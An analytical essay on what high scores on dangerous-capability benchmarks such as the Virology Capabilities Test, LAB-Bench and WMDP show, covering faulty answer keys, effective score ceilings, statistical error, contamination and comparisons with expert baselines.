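# Benchmark saturation in dangerous-capability evaluation: what a score above expert baselines shows

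## What dangerous-capability tests are for, and three meanings of "saturated"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model, usually a large language model, has an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The abilities of most concern are helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer systems, and doing AI research without human direction. Companies run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during training. Models now score higher than human specialists on many of them, and people in the field often call such tests "saturated". The word has at least three meanings, and what a developer can claim about its model depends on which one applies.

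Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. General-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, and testing is needed to find them. The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation concerns only the first. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses them or that the model itself pursues bad ends. Under this rule, a model that refuses harmful requests is not considered any safer, because users find ways around refusals.

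### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they know the model best and have the fullest access to it. They also have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. Ho and Berg (2025) surveyed eight companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and suggested putting more trust in third parties for this reason. Outside evaluators include SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cyberattacks and METR for automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models.

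Outside testers' findings depend on the access the developer gives them. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio eight days with two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 and switched off its biological content filters for the tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later model, also covers a "railfree" variant, which lacks the refusals that models are normally trained to give. Such access is part of elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and the removal of refusals.

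In principle, the design of a test starts with identifying the decision it will inform. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the next steps are to describe how harm could come about, derive the abilities a model would need for it, and set the level at which an ability counts as dangerous. In the paper's running example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the release of a system that might let ordinary programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

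The large developers have written such levels into standing policies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied one of them. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early results for a coming model, Astra, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, a level above the "High" rating of its earlier models. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent. At release, OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level. The company had planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

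Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the public version of the model with biological safeguards it had already used for an earlier model.

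### The tests that recur

Much of the evidence behind such judgements comes from automatically marked question sets. By Ho and Berg's count in mid-2025, these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public sets came up most often.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. Sixty-eight virologists supplied more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed these without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of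 material it considered too hazardous. A newer release, VCT-V2 of July 2026, has 279 questions, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual marking rule. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a test-taker must select every statement marked correct in the answer key and no others to earn the point, with no partial credit. Someone who judges each statement by tossing a coin gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. A score of 40% on this test therefore means much more than 40% on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

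LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, covers biology research more broadly, including finding papers, reading figures, using databases and handling genetic sequences. Its ProtocolQA part takes published laboratory protocols, introduces an error into each and asks the model to find the fix. The set used in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg doubt how relevant this is to misuse, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol. LAB-Bench's makers have since replaced it with LABBench2. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier and suited its tasks to the weak models of its day. Models score 26 to 46 points lower on the new test, which asks for free answers and often makes the model find the source document itself. A good part of the high scores on the old test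 evidently came from its format.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the test most like an exam. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers chose knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and removed sensitive material so that they could publish the set. They also intended it to test methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous material.

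In an agent task, the model gets a goal, software tools and an isolated computer, works through many steps, and submits a product that a program checks. In one biological design task that Reflection AI used, an attempt passes only if it satisfies four checks. Where many answers would be correct, as in parts of LABBench2, the program simulates the relevant laboratory step to test whether the model's design works. This removes the need for a list of right answers, but the program can have faults, and a design that passes might still fail in a real laboratory.

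### Ruling out and showing presence

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They say a high-scoring model may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

An easy test of dangerous capability checks for a skill that is necessary for the capability but not sufficient. Failing it rules out the capability in a weak model with little effort, but passing it shows only that a strong model has that one skill. Similarly, a five-minute test of reading music can exclude a candidate for conducting a symphony orchestra, but passing it doesn't show that the candidate can conduct.

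Even a low score clears a model only if the harmful task needs the missing ability and the user could not get it elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues note that people or other AI systems can sometimes supply what a model lacks. Testers must also have elicited the model's abilities well. In SecureBio's 2026 testing, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting its refusals as errors would have wrongly suggested that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

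Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes evidence much closer to the harm itself. In computer security, testers can get this evidence by having the model attempt a real attack under supervision. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack on it, so no quiz is needed to establish that it can. In biology, testers cannot run such a direct demonstration with a dangerous agent. The nearest substitute is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who do a task with a model's help to people who do it without.

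High scores on question sets are still some evidence, and they are stronger evidence when the questions resemble the real work. Ho and Berg think that beating experts on VCT gives more reason to worry about amateurs than beating them on WMDP, since VCT tests the unwritten know-how of the laboratory. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, on the ground that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 being the level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain such weapons). Anthropic had lost an argument that the model was safe, without finding proof that it was dangerous. The argument for safety has since weakened near the higher threshold, CB-2, as well. Anthropic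 still judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models.

A high score also doesn't lead to any particular decision by itself. Reflection AI's model Beam, which anyone may download, scored 52% on the text-only questions of VCT-V2, where experts scored 21.1%. The company still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", because under its rule the rating depends on whether a model adds materially to what comparable downloadable models already offer.

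### Three meanings of "saturated"

SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) said in one sentence of a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that models had in many cases passed human experts and that many of the tests were "pretty much saturated". Laurent and colleagues also combine these two claims when they describe results on the old LAB-Bench. The claims are different, because a test can still distinguish between models after they pass experts. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no agreed working definition of saturation in the literature. Under their own definition, the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and score close to the test's maximum, and they say explicitly that human-level performance does not imply saturation.

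A test can be saturated in three senses. It is *saturated at the ceiling* when a model's score has reached the effective ceiling, within statistical error. The effective ceiling is the score expected of a perfectly able test-taker, and it is below 100% if the test contains faulty questions, which are ambiguous, unanswerable as written, or have a wrong answer key. A model's headroom is the distance between its score and that ceiling. A test is *saturated for comparison* when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. It is *saturated for ruling out* when a model's score is too high to support a claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

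A hypothetical test shows how the three meanings differ. It has 200 questions and gives no partial credit. Twenty questions are faulty, and even a perfect test-taker would lose the marks for all of them, so the effective ceiling is 90%. Human specialists average 30%, which is the expert baseline, and the best specialist scores 40%. The developer has decided in advance that only a score clearly below 20% will count as evidence that a model lacks the ability. Three models, A, B and C, take the test. Other evidence shows that C is the most capable and A the least.

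| Scores of A, B and C | Saturated at the ceiling? | Saturated for comparison? | Saturated for ruling out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, 12%, 13% | No | Yes | No |
| 45%, 58%, 70% | No | No | Yes |
| 58%, 70%, 90% | Yes, by C | No | Yes |
| 88%, 89%, 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scores of 11% to 13% are too close together to rank the models, but all three are clearly under the line, so the test still serves its safety purpose. Akhtar and colleagues call this kind of bunching stagnation, and a better generation of models may end it. Scores of 45%, 58% and 70% cause the most confusion. Every model has beaten every expert, so the developer can no longer use the test to clear any of the models. But the test still ranks them properly, because the gaps between their scores are larger than the ten points or so that chance can produce in this range on 200 questions. The best model is still 20 points below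 the ceiling. In the next row, C has reached the ceiling, but the ranking still works because A and B have not.

The independence has one limit, which is that a score at the ceiling can never be a reason to think a model lacks the ability, because a perfect test-taker would do no better. A careless threshold can hide this. If the developer had set the threshold at 95% without checking the questions, no model could be expected to cross it, and even a model that answered perfectly would be judged harmless.

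A score below the expert baseline also doesn't always rule out a dangerous capability. A novice may need less help than an expert could give, so a model that scores below the baseline may still give enough help. In the example, a score of 20% is already too high to rule this out.

VCT looks like the case in the second row of the table. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, roughly double the experts' average. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored about 54%. The test was still separating models well after they had passed the experts. These scores suggest that the test's ceiling is not much below 54%, but it could be 60% or 95%. Does a score above the experts show that a model has reached the top of the test, that the test has stopped separating models, or only that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability?

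## How faulty questions set a test's highest attainable score

The ceiling of VCT depends on how many of its 322 questions are faulty, and a short formula connects the two. Imagine a test-taker who knows everything the test asks about and never slips. This person gets the point on every sound question. On a faulty question they give the answer that a well-informed specialist would defend, and they get the point only if it happens to match the answer key. Let e be the share of questions that are faulty and m the chance of such a match. The effective ceiling, C, is then:

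C = (1 − e) + e·m

The first term covers the sound questions, and the second the points that a correct test-taker earns on faulty ones. The formula can also be written as C = 1 − e(1 − m), which shows that a faulty question lowers the ceiling unless a correct test-taker would match its key anyway. If 20% of the questions are faulty and m is 0.25, the ceiling is 85%.

### How the marking rule affects m

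VCT's select-all marking usually keeps m low. If the key is wrong about one statement in a question with eight, someone who judges all eight correctly loses the whole point, so m is zero. If instead one statement has two reasonable readings and the test-taker has to guess which one the author meant, m is one half, and with two such statements it is one quarter. Setting m to zero for the whole test is reasonable if most of its faults are errors in the key, but it puts the ceiling somewhat too low if many are ambiguities.

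In single-choice tests, m is usually higher. When none of four options is right, the test-taker still has to pick one and matches the key one time in four. When two options are equally good, the chance is one in two. The intended answer is also often obvious despite the fault. In a post on a New York University website, one of the creators of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, discusses a physics question that misused a technical term and had an error in a formula. A physicist who wrote in about it could still tell that the keyed answer was right. For a question like that, m is close to 1 and the ceiling hardly changes. But if the key marks the wrong option, a test-taker who answers correctly loses the point, just as on VCT.

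The select-all rule, which makes guessing almost useless, lowers the ceiling in a second way. It tends to make e larger, because each statement is another chance for a mistake in the key. If the key is wrong about 2% of statements, independently of each other, then about 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions are faulty.

### A worked example

SecureBio measured GPT-5.5's score on VCT at 52.0%. If m is zero and the model gets no points on faulty questions, its score equals (1 − e) times the share of sound questions it solved. Dividing 52.0% by the ceiling, 1 − e, gives that share.

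| Share of faulty questions (e) | Effective ceiling (C) | Sound questions solved | Sound questions still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 52% | 155 |
| 10% | 90% | 58% | 122 |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 90 |
| 30% | 70% | 74% | 58 |
| 40% | 60% | 87% | 26 |
| 48% | 52% | 100% | 0 |

The model scored 52%. If 10% of the questions are faulty, it has solved a bit more than half of the solvable questions and could gain another 38 points. If 40% are faulty, it has solved 87% of the solvable questions and could gain only eight more points. We can't tell from the score alone which is true.

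The formula for the ceiling doesn't include the expert baseline, so the ceiling would be the same whether the virologists had averaged 10% or 50%. To find out how far a model is from the ceiling, one has to examine the questions.

A model's score, s, does set an upper limit on e, however. If the model gets no points it hasn't earned, its score can't exceed the ceiling, so e can be at most (1 − s)/(1 − m). GPT-5.5's score of 52% means at most 48% of the questions are faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of about 54%, also from SecureBio, lowers that limit to about 46%.

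xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model scored 67.4% on VCT, which may set a much tighter limit on the share of faulty questions. If the questions and marking rule were the same, at most about 33% of the questions would be faulty and the ceiling would be at least 67%. GPT-5.5 would then have solved no more than about 77% of the sound questions, and the table's rows for 40% and 48% would be impossible.

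This limit depends on several assumptions. xAI reports its result only as "accuracy" and does not name the version of the test or the marking rule. Its previous model, Grok 4.5, scored 65.5%, more than eleven points above SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap could be real, or it could come from a different set of questions or a more lenient marking rule. With partial credit, a test-taker who agrees with the key on seven of eight statements would get most of the point for a faulty question, and the limit would no longer hold. The calculation also assumes that Grok 4.6 matched none of the faulty keys. If it matched a fifth of them, the limit on e would rise from 33% to 41%.

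A high score shows that few of the questions are faulty, but a low score could mean that many are faulty or that the model is bad at virology.

### Which errors are really irreducible

The gap between the effective ceiling and 100% is often called irreducible error, because no gain in a model's ability can close it. The name can mislead, since the people who run the test can close the gap by repairing its faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous wording, wrong keys and improper grading of answers as reasons why a question may be invalid. Rewriting the question, correcting the key or fixing the marking program raises the ceiling.

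A linguistics study shows how many of a test's faults can be repaired. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a system has to pick the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as "bank" meaning the side of a river or a lender. The best systems had scored around 79% to 83% for years, and researchers thought the systems' design was the limit. Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the most suspicious questions and changed the answer key only where at least two of them agreed. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions as unanswerable.

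The researchers then marked GPT-5.5's existing answers against three versions of the key. The answers scored 85.4% on the original key, 91.8% on a 2022 correction and 95.6% on the new key. More than two-thirds of the model's apparent errors on the original key were therefore errors in the key. This result may be biased, because a panel built around GPT-5.5 had chosen which questions the lexicographers would review. But Claude Fable 5, released after the panel had chosen the questions, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

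Correcting the key can't help when competent experts disagree about the answer, or when the facts are unsettled. On the hard questions in this study, the lexicographers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.537, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote produces a key for such a question, but an expert who would have voted with the minority still loses the point.

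Experts may also disagree less if the test asks a slightly different question. The dictionary behind the test splits meanings very finely. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that readers don't reliably tell apart, the experts agreed more often and the best models scored 98.6% to 98.7%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how finely the test divided meanings. In biology, a test could similarly ask which steps in an experiment would work at all, rather than which next step is best. But a coarser question may miss the fine judgement that the test was meant to measure.

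Expert disagreement also overstates the number of faulty questions when experts make mistakes. For GPQA, specialists answered each other's questions and agreed with the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist later acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the rate to 74% and lowers the upper limit on faulty questions from 35% to 26%. These figures are for the full collection before filtering. According to the NYU post, the filtered set that people normally use should have far fewer faults. Disagreement can also understate the number of faulty questions, since two experts can share a misconception and agree on a wrong answer.

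A developer who says that a test has, for example, 20% irreducible error should say how much of that is wrong answer keys, how much is unsettled science, and how much is only disagreement among reviewers. If most of it is wrong answer keys, the developer could raise the highest attainable score by correcting them.

### How precise a score is

A score also has statistical error from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a huge pool of possible questions. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 52% on 322 questions, this is 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about 46.5% to 57.5%.

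SecureBio, however, reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, averaged over at least ten runs. This is so much smaller because it mostly reflects how the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers:

Variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

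Running the test K times divides the variance between runs by K but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. If SecureBio's 0.3 is a standard error over ten runs, a single run varies by only about one point. The choice of questions then contributes a standard error of about 2.6 points, nearly all of the total 2.8. Reducing that contribution would take more questions, since even another thousand runs wouldn't change it.

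The error could be larger still if the questions come in related groups. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. VCT's question writers contributed several questions each on average. If questions by the same writer share a topic or a way of thinking, the 322 questions provide less information than 322 independent ones would.

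The right error to use depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that measuring run-to-run noise is enough if one only cares about the specific questions in the test. This smaller error is the right one for a claim that GPT-5.5 has reached the ceiling of VCT, because that claim is about these 322 questions. A claim about how good GPT-5.5 is at practical virology, like nearly all safety claims, goes beyond these questions and needs the larger error.

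Most of the uncertainty about whether a model has reached the ceiling comes from estimating the ceiling. Suppose reviewers check 50 of the 322 questions, chosen at random, and find ten faulty. Their best estimate of e, the share of faulty questions, is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 30%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A model that scores 72% might have reached the ceiling or might be as much as 18 points below it.

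Unusually, *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates the highest score attainable given the errors in its test labels. Each label is based on two sources, which the paper calls "witnesses". The label was correct 99.3% of the time when the witnesses agreed and 93.5% when they disagreed. Weighting these rates by how often each case occurred gives an estimated ceiling of 97.1%. The estimate depends on one person's judgments of 197 short clips, three of which were wrong. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below the estimated ceiling, so the ceiling's exact value did not yet matter.

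### Comparing models near the ceiling

Comparisons between models can detect smaller differences than the 2.8 points suggest, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Comparing them question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison, removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives figures for models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. With total scores alone, two models must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. A paired comparison reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

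Wang also gives the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. On VCT, two models that each take the test once therefore need to be about 5.5 points apart for the difference to be detectable. The rise from o3's 43.8% to GPT-5.5's 52.0% is well above that threshold. The next rise, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 54%, is below it, although averaging over many runs could make a gap that small detectable.

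Such calculations are rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

There is a harder limit close to the effective ceiling, where too few sound questions are left to show that a new model is better. If 40% of VCT's questions are faulty, 193 are sound. A model that solves 187 of them scores 58%, and a later model that solves all 193 scores 60%. The later model wins all six questions on which they differ. If the two were equally able, and each of the six were equally likely to go either way, one of them would win all six about 3% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With only five such questions, one would win them all about 6% of the time, which is above the threshold. So once a model is within five sound questions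 of the ceiling, a single run can't show that even a perfect successor is better.

The faulty questions then start to matter more than the sound ones. A model that happens to match the answer key on 5% of the 129 faulty questions in this example gains about six points out of 322, as many as the perfect model gained by solving all the remaining sound questions. A ranking at this level may mostly reflect which models agree with the answer key's mistakes.

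Correcting faulty questions has changed how models rank on real tests, and not only at the very top. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models that Truong and colleagues considered. After a revision dealt with the invalid questions, it ranked second. On the word-sense test, a specialised system called SANDWiCH scored 86.6% with the original key and beat all the large language models. With the corrected key it scored 85.2%, about ten points behind GPT-5.5. After the correction, the leading models were too close to rank. GPT-5.5 was 0.39 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.95, even though the test has 4,861 questions.

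### Scores above the estimated ceiling

Sometimes a model scores above the estimated ceiling. Knowing the subject better can't explain this, since a perfect test-taker would only reach the ceiling. Unless the model was lucky, either the estimate is wrong or the model is getting points on faulty questions through something other than knowledge of the subject.

When a model scores above the estimated ceiling, the most likely explanation is often that the estimate is wrong. Suppose reviewers had concluded that 40% of VCT's questions were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 60%, and a model then scored 67% under the same marking rule. Even if it had solved every sound question, it would also have had to match the answer key on about 23 of the 129 faulty ones. That is very hard to do by accident when a match means reproducing a wrong pattern of four to ten marks, so it is more plausible that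 the reviewers called too many questions faulty. The listener in *TamilEOT* made three errors of this kind. Each time, all seven labellers had contradicted the listener, and a second hearing showed that the labellers were right.

If the estimate is right, the model may have seen the answers, because a model that has memorised the answer key will reproduce its mistakes. Keeping the questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one of them. One type arises during a particular run of the test, so the test's makers can't guarantee in advance that it won't occur.

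A model that has never seen the answers can also learn the mistakes question writers tend to make, such as common misconceptions or recurring kinds of typing error. The NYU post argues that improvement above the ceiling will come largely from getting better at predicting such mistakes, which it calls a useful skill in its own right. That may be true, but dangerous-capability evaluations aren't meant to measure that skill. SANDWiCH may be an example, since its score fell when the lexicographers corrected the key, as one would expect if it had learned some of the old key's errors.

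Evaluators can test these explanations by checking the model's answers to the questions that reviewers called faulty. If its answers match the key and new experts also accept the key after seeing the reasoning, the review was wrong. If its answers match keys that nobody can defend, the model has either seen those keys or learned to imitate the people who wrote them. Rewriting the questions so that a different answer becomes correct can help separate these two possibilities, because memorised answers will no longer be correct.

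A score below the ceiling can also include points from faulty questions, and nobody will notice. In the example with 40% faulty questions, a model that scored 58% could have solved 187 sound questions, or it could have solved 160 and matched the answer key on 27 faulty ones.

### Running out of hard questions

So far, the ceiling has come from faults in the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the word for a different problem, which is that a test runs out of informative questions as models improve. Their model starts from the score:

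s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the true quality of the AI system, ξ is any systematic bias (from leaked answers, for example) and ε is random noise. B is the validity of the test, and the lower it is, the noisier the scores. Validity is a weighted sum over the questions of how well each one separates the leading models. For a single question, this discriminating power is:

d = φ(θ − c)·(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, since a question that all models get right or all get wrong doesn't distinguish between them. The last factor, with z between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a question that developers or models have already seen or optimised for.

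Esposito and Zhang derive from this that, as c rises, easy questions stop providing signal and the remaining signal comes from hard questions near the models' level. They assume that the cost of writing a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Replacing questions that no longer provide signal therefore becomes increasingly expensive. They also argue that private test makers will invest too little because they capture only part of the benefit.

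The central point about easy questions seems right to me for sound questions, but the model has no highest score. In the first equation, a better system always has a higher expected score, but the score becomes less precise. Real scores have an upper limit, and random error shrinks near it. By Miller's formula, a score of 98% on 322 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 points at 52%. Near the top, a large gain in ability changes the score very little. High scores are therefore still less informative about ability, but not because of the loss of precision in the equation.

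Validity also doesn't have to fall as models improve. If nearly all the questions are too hard for today's models, a rise in c brings the models' ability closer to the questions' difficulty and makes the test more informative. A test can therefore get better before it gets worse. Esposito and Zhang's formula for d implies this, but when they later model how validity changes over time, they assume that higher ability makes validity fall faster.

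The formula's most serious omission is faulty questions. It treats a question with a wrong answer key as a very hard question, because even the best systems get it wrong. It then predicts that the question will become informative once models are good enough, which won't happen. Suppose 10% of VCT's questions are faulty and a model has solved 95% of the sound ones. About 15 sound questions and 32 faulty ones remain, so more than two-thirds of the remaining questions are faulty. Esposito and Zhang list contested answers as a typical feature of hard questions, which suggests that faults are more common among them. A simple repair would be to multiply d by the probability that the question is sound.

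Two other assumptions have less support than their role suggests. One is Esposito and Zhang's claim that question difficulty follows a roughly log-normal distribution, with many easy questions and a long tail of hard ones. They cite general works on testing but don't fit the distribution to any AI test. Their derivation doesn't need this assumption, but the distribution affects how quickly a test would saturate. VCT's distribution probably has a different shape, since its makers removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

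The evidence offered for the rising cost of hard questions is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that harder work costs more, but it is weaker evidence that the cost accelerates, which would be better tested with pay data for the tasks in between. The tasks also covered much more than writing test questions. Checking questions adds to the cost. GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, and the NYU post estimates that each question took roughly two hours of expert time, with only half an hour spent writing it.

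The model also leaves out an easier way to recover some range, which is to correct existing questions. This conflicts with Esposito and Zhang's recommendation that test makers keep their live questions secret while being open about their procedures. Secrecy protects against leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Philippov and colleagues could correct 211 answers in the word-sense test because the old key was public.

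## Comparisons with human experts

When a test's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults, so they usually judge a score against the expert baseline. That baseline depends on who the experts were, how long they had, what they could look up and how strict the marking was, all of which vary widely between tests.

### The virologists' score on VCT

To set the baseline for VCT, SecureBio asked virologists for their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas. The virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary from the week of the test's release. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources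 except language models and colleagues, and that the same select-all marking applied to them and to the models.

"Expert" is a broad term here. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, so the group could include doctoral students. The virologists had just under six years of experience on average.

The virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, but o3 took the whole test and each virologist took only part of it. Comparing a model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist answered is fairer, and o3 beat 94% of them on that basis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, beat 81%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, beat 75%. The virologists evidently differed a lot, since roughly one in five did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions they answered, even though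 its overall score was more than 15 points above the virologists' average.

By April 2026, AI models had outscored all the human experts they were compared with. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on VCT and three related tests. Two of these follow VCT's format: the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers practical work with pathogens that could be misused. The third, World Class Biology, has 96 questions that require very rare knowledge, and graders mark the free-form answers against a list of required points and disqualifying errors.

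| Test | Experts' average | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 52.0% |
| MBCT | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology | under 14% | 53.2% |

The expert figures for MBCT and HPCT come from Zhang and colleagues, and the one for World Class Biology comes from SecureBio by way of Reflection AI. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the first three tests. On World Class Biology, it outscored everyone except one person who answered only two questions. That exception means very little, since someone with a 30% chance on each question would get both right 9% of the time.

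Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every expert on VCT before GPT-5.5 did. Even unremarkable models now reach the experts' average. The model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* was roughly level with the experts on HPCT and on VCT's text-only questions, though it did no better than other openly available models. xAI reports the highest VCT score so far, 67.4% for Grok 4.6, but its model card gives no human score for comparison.

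### What all-or-nothing marking does to the average

Specialists averaged only 22% on questions in their own field, in large part because of the select-all marking rule. Under this rule, a virologist who is right about seven of eight statements gets the same mark as one who is wrong about all eight.

If a test-taker judges each of a question's k statements correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right and earning the point is pᵏ. On five-statement questions, accuracy of about 74% per statement gives a score of 0.74⁵, or 22%, and accuracy of about 88% gives about 52%. VCT's questions have between four and ten statements, and a given score requires higher accuracy per statement when a question has more of them.

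| Statements per question | Accuracy per statement behind 22.1% | Accuracy per statement behind 52.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 85% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% |
| 8 | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 94% |

The virologists were probably right about between two-thirds and six-sevenths of the statements they judged. GPT-5.5's 30-point lead in the raw scores shrinks to about 14 points per statement if the questions have five statements, and to about 8 if they have ten. That is still a large lead, but it is a lead over people who are already good advisers, and the raw scores make them look closer to ignorant.

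The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster. A virologist who recognises the problem may get every statement right, and one who misreads the experiment may get several wrong. Clustering lowers the accuracy that a given score implies, though not by much in a plausible case. For example, someone who gets every statement right on a tenth of five-statement questions, and 67% of the statements right on the others, also scores 22%, but with an accuracy per statement of 70% instead of 74%.

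Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for the amateurs in their study by also counting how many statements each person would have to add or remove to match the answer key. The same count for the virologists would show whether they were narrowly or badly wrong.

We also can't estimate the ceiling from a low average, because the average doesn't show how many of the lost points came from faulty questions. Assuming the virologists never match the answer key on faulty questions, they scored about 28% on VCT's sound questions if 20% of the questions are faulty, and about 37% if 40% are. Both scores are plausible for a person working alone for half an hour or less, so the baseline gives no reason to prefer one estimate of the ceiling to the other.

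According to AI Frontiers, experts score 60% on WMDP, the exam-like test, while o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores around 87%. Expert scores can therefore be far below the highest score achievable on a test, in this case by at least 25 points or so.

### One expert, the best expert and a panel

"Above human experts" can mean above the average expert, the best expert, or the consensus of a group of experts, and these baselines can be far apart. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory knowledge on which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so the models outperformed most experts but not the experts' consensus.

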